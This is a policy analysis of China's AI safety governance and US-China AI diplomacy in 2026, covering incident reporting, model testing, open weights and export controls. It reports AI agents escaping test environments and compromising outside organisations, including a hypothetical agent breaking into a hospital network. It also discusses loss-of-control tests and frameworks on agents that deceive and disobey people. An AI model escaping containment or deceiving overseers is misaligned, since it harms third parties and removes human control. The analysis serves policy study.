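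Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, written after version 2.0, argues that the CAC had become cautious about new binding rules and used the annual framework to keep its influence without them. The CAC has since issued binding rules on AI companions, so it does not avoid them altogether. But those rules deal with emotional dependence and children, and the framework's provisions on the gravest risks are still only guidance.

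TC260's work from 2024 covered both labelling and loss of control. Labelling became law within a year, but there was still no binding test for loss of control 27 months later. Labelling was easier because the technique existed, the harm was visible, and the CAC already supervised the companies and platforms concerned. Tests for loss of control are less mature, and strict ones could delay the models China's technology companies compete on.

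A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* thought that AI safety had risen much higher on Beijing's agenda even before Mythos, but that officials were still undecided about it. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) finds that Chinese policymakers largely regard AI as powerful but governable. Officials who believe that can take the warnings seriously and still see no hurry to write them into law.

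So the precedent gives reason to expect that some provisions will become binding, probably starting with those on agents. It gives much less reason to expect a compulsory test for biological weapons or a limit on self-improving AI. An early sign would be a new edition of the AI Safety Standards System, the blueprint that WG9 has a mandate to work on. When WG9 began in the spring of 2026, TC260 had not yet updated that blueprint even for version 2.0.

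## Do China's rules at home support what it offers abroad?

China's domestic rules best support its foreign offers on open-weight models, which Chinese companies could still publish without official approval in the autumn of 2026. The support is weakest on incident alerts and model testing. China has agreed to set up a channel for alerts, and one of its leading standards officials wants countries to accept each other's test results, but China's rules do not yet produce much of the information it would have to share.

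### An escaped agent: a hypothetical case

Suppose a laboratory in Hangzhou is testing an unreleased AI agent. The agent gets out of its test environment, finds an unknown flaw in widely used software and breaks into the network of an American hospital group before an engineer notices. OpenAI's agents did something similar to Hugging Face in July 2026. AI companies and independent security researchers told the public about that summer's escapes, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026).

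The laboratory would first have to look at the CAC's National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures, which took effect on 1 November 2025. They apply to anyone who runs a network in China or provides services over one. The operator grades each incident on a four-level scale and must report any that reach the second-lowest level, "relatively major", or higher. A leak of personal data on more than a million people would reach that level, as would direct losses of more than 5 million yuan (about $740,000).

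An ordinary company has four hours to tell the CAC's office in its province. If the incident is in one of the two highest grades, that office has another hour to tell the national CAC. Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to tell the police and their sector's regulator. So the CAC in Beijing could know about the hospital by seven in the morning.

But it is doubtful that the laboratory has to report at all. The measures define an incident as harm to networks, systems or data that has a negative effect on the state, society or the economy. This definition best fits an operator whose own systems have failed or come under attack. The laboratory's systems are working, and the damage is in another country. A cautious lawyer would advise reporting anyway, but a laboratory that wanted to keep quiet could argue that it didn't have to report.

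TC260's emergency-response guide of September 2025 is more relevant, because it helps companies sort AI incidents by type and severity and respond to them. However, it is voluntary and written for providers of generative AI services, while the agent in this case has no users yet. Thirteen Chinese companies also signed voluntary commitments on agent safety in February 2026, according to Concordia AI.

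If the laboratory does report, the news should reach the top leadership quickly. Asia Society expects this of the CAC's assessments of AI threats because Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, has a position in the Party commission above the CAC. But no published rule requires the CAC to inform He Lifeng's negotiators, the Foreign Ministry or anyone in Washington. A senior official would have to decide to send the alert while the hospitals were still under attack.

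The laboratory could not easily bypass the government either. Chinese rules from 2021 forbid anyone from giving details of an undisclosed software flaw to a foreign organisation other than the product's maker. The Data Security Law requires official approval before a company gives data stored in China to a foreign law-enforcement agency. The engineer could warn the American company that makes the software, but could not send the agent's logs to the FBI without permission.

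| Step in the hypothetical case | Rule | Time limit | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The laboratory tells the provincial CAC office | Incident-reporting measures | 4 hours | A clear duty to report harm done abroad |
| The provincial office tells the national CAC | Incident-reporting measures | 1 hour, for the two highest grades | A grade for AI that escapes control |
| The CAC tells the officials who run the channel | None published | None | A named office |
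| Beijing alerts Washington | The September 2026 understanding | None | A threshold, a deadline and a contact point |

China could close most of these gaps without a new law. The CAC could amend its measures to cover AI systems that escape control, wherever the victim is. The leadership would then have to name an office to pass reports of these incidents abroad. An alert need not include a model's weights or design, so the main drawback would be embarrassment, and the burden on Chinese developers would be smaller than that of most other safety measures.

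### Testing before release

Bessent's other two subjects for the dialogue are harder. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) lists them as human oversight and reviews of advanced models before deployment.

On the first of these, Chinese officials would have two separate systems to describe. The filing system is compulsory, but its tests concern content. The tests for dangerous capabilities at Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, are closer to what American officials want to discuss, but CAICT's are voluntary. CAICT does publish unwelcome results, such as its finding, reported by Concordia AI, that most of the coding models it tested lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. But such results usually do not name the products, so an American negotiator could not tell from them which companies to ask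 about.

The main US testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has agreements to test models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and xAI, but it cannot stop a release. In June 2026 an executive order created a classified process for testing the cyber capabilities of the most advanced models. It encourages developers to give the government access up to 30 days before release, but participation is voluntary, according to Asia Society. Companies can therefore refuse the American tests, though these are more relevant to catastrophic risk than China's compulsory tests, which reveal little about it.

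Secrecy makes comparison even harder. The American benchmark is classified because the score at which officials start to worry could reveal something about their own cyber operations, so they are unlikely to tell China the score. The two governments could more easily compare procedures, such as how long testers have with a model and whether they may try to remove its safeguards.

China can offer many principles on human oversight but few binding duties. The May 2026 guidelines on AI agents are the most practical Chinese text on the subject and would give the two delegations something specific to discuss, but they don't bind companies.

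### Accepting each other's test results

Zhou Bowen, who chairs TC260's working group on AI safety, wants to explore a more ambitious kind of cooperation, in which regulators accept evaluation results from other countries instead of repeating the tests. Governments already practice this kind of mutual recognition for many industrial products.

Zhou has not published a detailed plan. For a frontier model, a scheme would probably need four steps:

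1. The countries agree on a danger and a way to test for it, for instance a set of hacking exercises with the same tools, time limit and number of attempts.
2. Each country approves laboratories that are competent to run the test.
3. An approved laboratory tests a specific version of a model and records its settings and safeguards.
4. The other country's regulator accepts the result, perhaps after repeating a sample of the exercises.

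With mutual recognition, each country would test its own models and share only the results. The main attraction for China and the United States is that neither would have to hand its unreleased models to the other. Chinese researchers have argued that a meaningful safety assessment requires access to the system, and Asia Society warns that people in Washington can easily take this as pressure to share sensitive American technology.

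Each government would then have to trust laboratories that the other one licenses or funds. The United States could check Chinese results fairly well, because anyone can download many of the leading Chinese models and repeat the tests. American officials would still benefit from seeing the results before a model is released. China could not download Claude or GPT, whose weights are secret, so it would have to rely more on trust.

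The first step is the furthest along, since Shanghai AI Laboratory already runs some of its tests on the British safety institute's software. The fourth step is the weakest because no Chinese regulator requires a test for dangerous capabilities, so there is no such test for a foreign result to replace. The filing tests wouldn't serve this purpose, because foreign governments have no use for a certificate on "core socialist values" and the CAC is unlikely to let a laboratory abroad judge whether a chatbot respects them.

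A small trial with one country, covering one danger, would be more realistic than a general agreement with the United States. Singapore is the obvious candidate because it has already worked with a Chinese institute on red-teaming. A trial would also show whether two laboratories get the same result when they test the same model, which a regulator would want to know before relying on either laboratory.

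### Why China lets others download its best models

Open-weight models are the most valuable thing China offers other countries in AI. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) points out that Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked in the top three on one index of model performance. A government with its own computers can keep using such a model even if relations with China deteriorate, and no American company offers its best model on those terms.

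China also benefits from releasing its models openly. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* argues that these releases corrected the impression that China was far behind, put Chinese technology into workflows around the world and may have won the country some goodwill. Chinese leaders have publicly endorsed the practice. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) quotes Xi telling the Shanghai conference in July to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", in a speech that also warned of AI's risks.

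Chinese officials allowed the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, and Tech Policy Press infers that they did not consider the risk unacceptable. That is plausible, but China does not require a review of open weights before release. Officials may have weighed the dangers and accepted them, or nobody with the power to object may have measured them.

By the summer some officials were considering limits. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, the authorities met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in July to discuss restricting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, including unreleased ones. According to Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*, China may introduce "tiered governance", which would treat open models differently depending on their risk.

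The Tongji University scholars Liao and Zhang have proposed assigning models to such tiers by their capability and by how widely they could spread. The lowest tier would be for models that are weak or have restricted distribution, and the middle tier would be for models that have both civilian and harmful uses but whose distribution can still be controlled. This would let China keep giving most models away while holding back the few in the highest tier. It would also require someone to test each model before release, so the gap in China's testing rules matters here too.

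### GLM-5.3 and Kimi

Z.ai is the clearest example of what a Chinese company may do without such a rule. When it announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, it withheld the weights and gave access only to trusted partners. The company said the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned (Cornelißen, *GLM-5.3*, 2026). Z.ai then spent two extra weeks on safety evaluation and published the weights on 28 August (凤凰网, *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御*, 2026).

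Z.ai's own figures show why it hesitated. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 on CyberGym, a test of finding software flaws, up from 77.2 for GLM-5.2 and slightly above the scores Z.ai gave for Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a flaw into a working attack, the score rose from 24.4 to 54.4, though Cornelißen notes that GLM-5.3 was still behind both American models at exploiting flaws.

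The best argument for the release is that the model finds flaws better than it exploits them, which makes it more useful to people who repair software than to people who attack it. Z.ai also launched a code-scanning service at the same time. But the exploitation score more than doubled in a single version, so the argument may not hold for the next one.

A Concordia AI researcher said in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) that, to the best of their knowledge, no Chinese laboratory before Z.ai had publicly justified delaying open weights on safety grounds. According to the same source, Z.ai screens risky requests, monitors what the model is doing and has trained it to refuse malicious tasks. Screening and monitoring work only while Z.ai or another careful provider runs the model, so a downloaded copy comes with only the trained refusals.

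GLM-5.3's licence does little to prevent misuse. It requires a security review only from organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion that want to offer the model to others as a service. Companies of that size have lawyers and reputations to protect. The clause doesn't cover criminal groups, which would ignore it anyway. The hardware requirement is a more effective obstacle. Cornelißen puts the minimum at 217 gigabytes and calls the hurdle brutal, though a well-funded group could rent what it needed.

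Moonshot, by contrast, was limiting the help its Kimi models give with cyberattacks, AI Safety in China reported in October. A limit in Moonshot's own service can stop many users, and Moonshot can tighten it later, but it doesn't affect the copies of Kimi K3 that people had already downloaded.

Both companies acted voluntarily, and another developer could publish an equally capable model with no delay. Still, Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks and remained competitive. Regulators could cite this as proof that a waiting period is practical for a Chinese company if they wanted to require one.

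### The export controls of October 2026

On 16 October the ministries of commerce and of science and technology proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to China's list of prohibited and restricted exports. The public could comment until 15 November. The ministries do not appear to have published a final version since, but exporters already have to register certain technology transfers abroad.

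Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would, for example, prohibit exports of the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive state data, and of agents that serve national defence, core government work or critical information infrastructure. The draft would restrict exports of other items, including designs for some advanced AI chips. The next table shows how it would probably treat different ways of sharing AI.

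| What someone wants to share abroad | Probable treatment |
|---|---|
| Use of a model through a website, an app or an API, which connects other software to a model on the developer's computers | Outside the controls |
| Technology already public through open-source release or academic papers | Outside the controls |
| A first open-source release that contains restricted technology | Simplified licence |
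| A model with restricted technology, installed on computers abroad | Licence, simplified if a Chinese company runs the computing centre |
| Unpublished weights with restricted technology, sent to a foreign safety tester | Licence |
| Core technology of models trained on key sensitive state data | Prohibited |

The row on first releases is an inference from AsiaOne's report, which describes both an exemption for technology that is already public and simplified licences for exports of open-source technology. If published models are exempt, the simplified licence presumably covers models that have not yet been published. If this is right, some Chinese developers would for the first time need official permission before putting weights online. That would give China a legal way to stop a dangerous model before its release.

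The licence would improve safety only if officials used it to ask for evidence about a model's dangerous capabilities. An export official who checks whether a model contains restricted technology may never ask whether it can design a pathogen. If officials also asked for tests of such capabilities, laboratories would have a strong reason to develop good tests, and foreign regulators could recognise the Chinese results.

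The ministries cite safety among their reasons, saying that AI technology could escape control or spread improperly, and they mention systems that write and modify malicious software by themselves. The draft also protects commercial and state secrets. Cui Fan, a professor at the University of International Business and Economics, told Global Times that updating the list helps prevent others from "cherry-picking" cutting-edge technologies. After the July conference, a contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* had wondered whether talk of restrictions came from concern about AI's behaviour or from fear of leaks. Fear of leaks better explains much of the list, such as chip design and voiceprint recognition.

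The controls would hardly affect what China already gives other countries. Models that are already open would stay open, and AI Safety in China described the draft as "not the end of open weight". A WAICO member might have to wait for a licence to run a new, unpublished Chinese model on its own servers, but not to use it through an API. API access would leave the member dependent on a Chinese provider, which open-weight models help countries avoid.

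Researchers should also be able to share most safety findings freely abroad, because published papers are exempt. Foreign testers could use an API to check whether a model refuses dangerous requests, but they would need the model's weights to examine its internal workings or see how easily someone could remove its safeguards. Neither AsiaOne nor Global Times reports an exemption for safety research. China would give up little by adding one, and it would support the exchanges on testing that both governments say they want.

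The draft is also awkward for Chinese diplomacy because China has complained about technology restrictions in almost every text it has written on AI. Asia Society reported that visitors to the July conference found export controls and company blacklists had become the main grievance there. A commerce ministry spokesperson said the Chinese list did not target any country. That differs from the American chip rules, but the difference will matter little to a foreign company that fails to get a licence. The United States has gone further in at least one case, using export law to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5. Asia Society thought this might push other countries towards Chinese open models.

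### Which agency could keep a promise?

Different officials would be responsible for each of these commitments. Asia Society uses the term "expertise-authority gap" for the split between technical skill and the power to act, which it sees in both Beijing and Washington. The table applies this idea to four possible commitments.

| Promise | Who in China has the expertise? | Who in China has the authority? | Difficulty on the American side |
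|---|---|---|---|
| To report an escaped agent | The developer and the national cybersecurity emergency team | The CAC at home; the top leadership for an alert abroad | The Treasury leads the talks, but security agencies handle cyberattacks |
| To share test results | Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT | Nobody clearly, for models that are not public services | CAISI cannot compel a company, and some results are classified |
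| To hold back dangerous weights | Developers and a few laboratories | The commerce ministry, if the export draft takes effect | No agency clearly owns decisions on release |
| To keep humans in military decisions | The armed forces | The armed forces' own chain of command | The Treasury has no authority over the military |

The commerce ministry is the newcomer among the bodies in this table. Its export powers give it more influence over companies than the Foreign Ministry has, and it already takes part in the trade talks that led to the AI dialogue. But the planning commission and other higher-ranking bodies can intervene when a case involves strategic technology or national security. A promise from commerce officials about open weights would therefore be more reliable if the planning commission had agreed to it first.

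The American side is no more settled. Bessent has the president's trust but only a small staff for AI. The White House removed Collin Burns, a new head of CAISI, after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. Officials later reportedly told the center to temporarily stop publishing its evaluations. Chinese negotiators who reached an understanding with CAISI would have reason to doubt that it would last.

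Asia Society argues that these divisions may be a more immediate constraint than mistrust, because without agencies able to follow through, the leaders' support creates a channel but no lasting process. This explains well why the Geneva talks led to so little. It explains China's current choices less well, because Chinese leaders can assign a task when they want to. In the same analysis, Asia Society calls the Chinese system "fragmented by design" and describes Xi as dividing AI among senior officials rather than giving it to one. He could make the CAC or another body the regulator for frontier AI if he wanted one, so the lack of a regulator is partly a decision about priorities.

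Asia Society suggests that biological, radiological and nuclear risks may be the easiest place to start, since neither China nor the United States wants third parties to gain such capabilities. The US Department of Energy and its nuclear security agency have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks under top-secret conditions since 2024. Chinese laboratories do not appear to have similar arrangements with China's security services, so China would need to decide who could see such tests before its experts could discuss them with American counterparts.

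The choice is simpler for incidents, because the CAC already receives reports and has staff to act on them. It will therefore matter who is in the Chinese delegation at the next round. Asia Society would look for Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, who would bring expertise, while a senior CAC official would have the authority to change the reporting rules.

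## Do outside observers see substance or diplomatic signalling?

Most outside observers agree that China's diplomacy on AI safety has so far bound it to very little, but they disagree about why. Some think Beijing will refuse any limit on its AI while it is trying to catch up with the United States. Others think Beijing has its own worries about AI that careful talks could build on. The dispute is partly about trust and partly about facts, such as which government wanted the 2026 dialogue.

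### What would count as substance

Signalling means making a statement or gesture for its effect on an audience without committing to much. The table lists four kinds of evidence that an initiative is more than signalling.

| Evidence | Example that would count | Example that would not |
|---|---|---|
| A named body with staff and money | An office with a budget that answers the incident channel at night | An announcement that a channel will exist |
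| A duty the state can enforce | A rule that lets a regulator stop the release of an untested model | A framework that recommends testing |
| Disclosure at some cost | A report to Washington that a Chinese agent has escaped | A speech on how seriously China takes safety |
| Changed conduct | A developer withholds a model because of its test results | A developer pledges to do what it already does |

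Damaging disclosures are the hardest sign of substance to fake. A government that only wanted to look responsible would be very unlikely to volunteer that one of its laboratories had lost control of an AI agent. Other signs are less reliable, because a government can staff an office and give it nothing to do, and a company can hold back a model because it would rather sell access.

A diplomatic signal to foreigners can also have substantive effects at home. Chinese officials are unlikely to work with Americans on a sensitive subject until their leaders have approved it. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, called this approval a "green light from the top" at a discussion in Washington on 6 October. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University thought before the September summit that a formal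 agreement might be nearly impossible, but said in ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) that Trump and Xi only needed to "create political space" by acknowledging that AI endangered both countries.

Signalling can also replace substance, since a government that has already won credit for a speech has less reason to act on it. A diplomatic motive is therefore weak evidence for or against substance, and the better evidence is what officials and companies do afterwards.

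### Would more pressure make Beijing negotiate?

Chris McGuire's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* makes the most detailed case against expecting good faith from Beijing. McGuire, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, led White House policy on AI and China under Biden. Writing before the May 2026 summit, he argued that Beijing mainly feared falling further behind the United States. He thought it worried much less about terrorists with dangerous models and saw safety talks as a way to get technology.

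McGuire relies mostly on China's past behaviour. Its diplomats complained about export controls in Geneva in 2024, and it has long refused substantive arms control with the United States. He says leading Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and believe that concessions to Washington contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. He expects them to see limits on AI in the same way.

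McGuire also thinks Chinese leaders lack a formative scare like the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. American and Soviet negotiators achieved nothing on nuclear weapons before the crisis, but within nine months of it they had agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests. China was not a party to that crisis and has not faced a similar one since.

He calls the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons sensible but probably "a class of one", because neither military would willingly give up AI anywhere else. Bessent says the leaders agreed at the Shenzhen meeting that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", which would be a counterexample if China confirmed it.

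McGuire proposes limiting talks to safety and combining them with "maximum pressure". The United States would stop China from buying American AI chips, renting them through the cloud, smuggling them through other countries or making its own with American tools. He estimates that this could widen the American lead from eight months to eighteen or twenty-four. He reasons that a China that far behind would want limits on American AI, and would keep its own promises for fear that Washington would catch it cheating and retaliate.

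Chinese officials' reaction to Anthropic's Mythos model partly supports this reasoning. Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society wrote in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* that officials first treated Mythos as hype, or as a pretext for restricting China's access. They then began to worry that American companies could build powerful hacking tools, keep them from China and leave Chinese telecoms and logistics exposed. An American lead had given Beijing a reason to want rules on misuse and crisis communication, much as McGuire would predict. But the change came without his maximum pressure, while Washington was allowing Nvidia to sell China more capable chips.

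Later events fit McGuire's theory less well. In October, China Daily cited a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese models trailed American ones by about 3 per cent on benchmark scores, down from 9 per cent in May. By his theory, a smaller gap should have made China less willing to deal, yet in September it agreed to the incident channel. McGuire could fairly answer that the channel does not limit what China can build, so it is weak evidence about whether China would accept agreements that do.

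Pressure could also damage the talks it is meant to help. When Amodei's September essay proposed a similar combination of chip controls and cooperation, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook", ABC News reported. But less than two weeks later, China accepted the channel with the controls still in force. So pressure does not rule out small agreements, though there is no evidence yet that it produces large ones.

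### Does China want chips in return for safety?

Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, rejects a "chips for safety" deal, which he defines as Washington easing export controls on advanced AI chips in return for Beijing promising stronger safety measures. His Carnegie colleague Matt Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, also rejects the idea and thinks safety measures adopted as a half-hearted concession would not work. McGuire opposes such a deal too, but goes further than either by claiming that Beijing pursues safety talks mainly to get technology.

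There is good evidence that China wants the chips. It raised export controls in Geneva, and McGuire says Chinese companies and leaders have repeatedly called them the biggest constraint on the country's AI. He expected China to produce only about 2 per cent as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026. In *The outcomes and potential implications of the Trump-Xi Summit 2.0* (Jerdén, Tiezzi and colleagues, 2026), Björn Jerdén, director of the Swedish National China Centre, counts easing technology restrictions among Xi's four main aims for the September visit.

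Chinese experts also link AI safety talks to technology restrictions, though more gently. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao Qian (2026) asks both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a round of talks. She says this would protect the dialogue, and she does not ask Washington to lift existing controls. An American sceptic could still object that such pauses would give China a reason to keep scheduling talks.

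Other evidence suggests that China's participation does not depend on getting chips. Jerdén and colleagues found no easing of export controls in the September outcome, but China still agreed to the dialogue and the channel. The United States tightened its controls again three days before the Shenzhen meeting, where Xi still called for closer communication on AI risks.

Beijing has also held up purchases of Nvidia's H200 chips, even though the Trump administration approved the sales, several contributors to DigiChina noted in May. Lizzi C. Lee described an argument inside China between AI companies that needed the computing power and security officials who feared dependence on American technology. Given the delay, getting chips is probably not the government's top priority.

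The H200 is a weaker test than it looks, though. It is not Nvidia's best chip, and Chinese officials may have wanted to protect demand for domestic chips while still hoping to get better American ones or the equipment to make their own. Washington had also approved the sales without asking for safety measures, so China didn't have to offer any.

China brings up chips whenever it can, but in 2026 it did not make relief from chip restrictions a condition for talking about safety. The channel for those talks required so little of China that it could agree without getting anything in return. Nobody knows whether China would demand relief in exchange for a bigger promise, such as a limit on what its companies may train.

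### The case for narrow talks

Sheehan calls his alternative "AI safety in parallel". Each country would reduce the risks of its own AI because that serves its own security, whatever the other does. Talks would help by spreading knowledge of how to test AI for dangerous capabilities and by letting each government see what the other is doing. Binding agreements would also help, but the approach wouldn't depend on them.

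Sheehan's approach partly answers McGuire because it does not depend on good faith. If a Chinese official says the government takes a risk "very seriously", the Americans don't have to believe it. They can ask how Chinese laboratories test for that risk, and Sheehan thinks a detailed conversation often shows whether anyone has thought hard about it. He admits that understanding a danger does not guarantee action, and that his approach may not be enough.

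Technical exchanges also carry a risk, since a good test for a dangerous skill can help someone build that skill. Sheehan would weigh how much each technique improves a model's safety against how much it improves its capability. If a technique made a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable, he would want even an adversary to adopt it. Officials will rarely have such clear numbers, so they would often have to guess. Singer would limit exchanges by subject. The two sides could discuss how to organise a red team, for example, but not the prompts that make a model reveal sensitive data or the specialised biology knowledge that developers put into it.

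Singer thinks such a conversation has become possible since 2024 because Chinese institutions now run their own tests for extreme risks. This is his best evidence, but the scientists who run these tests may be sincere and still have no say over what companies release. American negotiators could come away impressed by expertise that the Chinese government doesn't use.

Dylan Welch, in the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*, expected little from the September summit but wanted the leaders to start building channels they would need later. He pointed to the summer's incidents, of which those involving OpenAI's agents were the best known. Anthropic also found that its models had compromised three outside organisations in July, and models from Google and China's Moonshot had acted outside the limits of safety tests. American and Chinese developers therefore have the same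 problem and could learn from each other's mistakes, whether or not their governments trust each other.

Others wanted the talks to be more ambitious. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged officials to discuss slowing frontier development, which both governments soon ruled out. At the October Brookings event, James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis said arms control was the wrong framework for now, because the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data to negotiate. He preferred standards, principles and guidelines. His approach is realistic, but China has already signed many sets of principles, so another would show little unless it led to tests or reports.

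### A debate about control

Channing Lee of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American non-profit, argues in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026) that outsiders look for the wrong debate in China. She writes that Americans argue about safety and speed, meaning how fast companies should build stronger models before anyone knows how to secure them, while the main tension in China is between control and speed. Officials want people and businesses to adopt AI quickly, but they don't want it to weaken the Communist Party's command of information, data and social order.

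Her main evidence is an essay that State Security Minister Chen Yixin published in September in a journal affiliated with the CAC. Chen listed six categories of AI risk and put political security first. He warned that hostile forces could use fake recordings and automated accounts to divide society, and that a convincing forgery of a senior leader could set off unrest. He proposed stronger Party leadership, tighter management of data and online information, better monitoring and more domestic technology, but did not suggest slowing AI development.

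The other half of Lee's argument concerns a government plan called "AI+", which aims for more than 70 per cent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. She thinks the planning and industry ministries favour speed, while the CAC and Chen's ministry favour control. Specialists in catastrophic risk have far less authority than either group. Lee also finds little sign in public military doctrine that the armed forces favour restraint.

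If Lee is right, Xi and Trump can both endorse human control of AI and mean different things by it. She wonders "whose control" Xi has in mind. Her account also explains why China can have strict rules for chatbots and no binding tests for dangerous capabilities without being insincere about either.

Catherine Thorbecke (2026) gives the best reply in *The AI arms race has a new front*, arguing that a government so attached to control has good reason to fear machines that nobody controls. TC260's Framework 3.0 supports her argument, because the CAC guided its development and it discusses at length agents that deceive and disobey people. Lee herself says the two camps are hard to separate in practice. Her account is more convincing on what Chinese officials prioritise than on what they would refuse to discuss.

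However, confidence in the state's power may reduce the sense of urgency. In *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (The Straits Times, 2026), Lily Kuo of The New York Times reports that Beijing could respond to a runaway AI by unplugging it, blacking out the internet and rounding up the people responsible. These measures might stop a system that runs in one Chinese data centre, but they would not stop copies of an open-weight model on computers abroad, or an agent that finishes an attack before anyone notices.

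The lack of public alarm in China is also hard to interpret. Yaqiu Wang's *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (2026) attributes the quiet to political control rather than consent. Foreign negotiators therefore should not assume that ordinary people in China are relaxed about AI, and they cannot count on the public to hold the government to its promises, as American campaigners and company employees try to do.

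Older official documents support a more sceptical reading. China Media Project's *China’s Global AI Firewall* notes that the State Council's 2017 AI plan named higher international status as the main benefit, ahead of security and economic growth. A year later, Xi told the Politburo that AI was a "strategic lever" in global competition. These texts show that prestige was a motive from the start, but they predate today's models, so they cannot show whether Chinese leaders have since also become worried about AI's risks.

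### Are Chinese companies changing?

Thorbecke, a Bloomberg columnist who covers technology in Asia, was unimpressed by the Shenzhen summit. She called Bessent's formula on autonomous military action "the lowest imaginable bar" for cooperation. She saw more progress at companies, writing that safety was becoming "harder for China's AI industry to treat as a sideshow".

The starting point was low. One analysis that she cites covered 857 model releases between 2021 and 15 September 2026, and found that developers had published a safety report for only 3.6 per cent of them, or about 31. By 1 December, several Chinese companies had gone further:

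- Tencent published an 81-page system card, a document on a model's abilities and risks, for its Hy4 model. It included independent evaluations of frontier risks, a first for a major Chinese AI company.
- DeepSeek hired an outside party to assess whether V4 Pro could escape human control.
- Moonshot reduced the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro.
- Alibaba added new guardrails to its latest flagship and kept a more powerful version closed.

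Tencent's report comes closest to a disclosure that could hurt the company, because an outside evaluator can find things a company would rather keep quiet. Moonshot changed its conduct by giving up some of what its model could do. Alibaba's decision is harder to interpret, since a closed model is also easier to charge for. Thorbecke does not report that the assessment of V4 Pro changed how DeepSeek released it. According to Channing Lee, DeepSeek had reportedly run earlier internal tests for frontier risks without publishing the results.

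All of this is recent and voluntary, and a company under commercial pressure could drop it with the next model. It is also weak evidence about Beijing's diplomacy. Lee thinks political content is still the more pressing worry for most Chinese developers, because breaking the rules on it can threaten their business. But if such reports became normal, Chinese negotiators would have something to share that foreign governments could check.

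Thorbecke also reports that Chinese officials plan legislation covering the whole life cycle of AI. A law could make these practices mandatory if it covers dangerous capabilities and models that companies use internally. Until the government publishes a draft, the plan is closer to signalling than substance, especially as China has been promising an AI law since 2023.

She is more persuasive when she argues that safety research in China weakens a familiar American argument, that the United States can't slow down because nobody in China cares about the danger. For example, a Shanghai laboratory with ties to Fudan University tested five leading open-weight models and found the building blocks of loss of control already present and measurable.

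### Voices from Europe and developing countries

Jerdén judges the September summit by Xi's goals, which were to win relief from technology restrictions, prevent a new trade war, gain recognition as an equal and weaken American support for Taiwan. Jerdén thinks Xi got an extension of the trade truce to 10 January 2027 and some symbolic success, citing the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, on the latter. He describes the AI dialogue and channel as "progress in cooperation". On this reading, cooperation on AI safety was a modest by-product of a visit that was mostly about other things, which suggests that it was a lower priority but not that it was insincere.

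Singaporean journalist Lim Min Zhang (2026), in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, sees Beijing as sincere and active, and as wanting "an equal seat" where countries set AI standards. This view fits China's rejection of Amodei's slowdown and its acceptance of a channel in which both governments have the same duties. If Lim is right, China would also be a difficult partner on safety, because it may refuse a sensible rule if Americans wrote it.

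The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) takes a similar view from Pakistan, a founding member of WAICO. It contrasts Beijing's rejection of a slowdown with its release of a risk framework the same month. Lian Jye Su of the research group Omdia told the newspaper that AI was a "core sovereignty capability" for China, which was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies. In Egypt, The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* blames Washington more directly, arguing that its aggressive approach to China risks conflict and upends progress towards a global framework for AI safety.

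Two publications are not enough to show what the developing world thinks. Governments' actions are better evidence, and dozens of governments have joined WAICO. They may also judge substance by different standards. A government that lacks computers and trained staff gains more from a working model and a course for its engineers than from an alert system between two rich rivals. China could therefore deliver what it promised these countries and still do little about frontier risks.

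### How Chinese experts answer the charge

Official media answer the charge of signalling by pointing to China's activity. A China Daily commentary says China combines diplomacy with "institution-building and practical initiatives" and is helping to shape global governance. The new institutions exist, so the claim about institution-building is true. But governments can create institutions for show, and the commentary does not mention any power to make a developer change a dangerous model.

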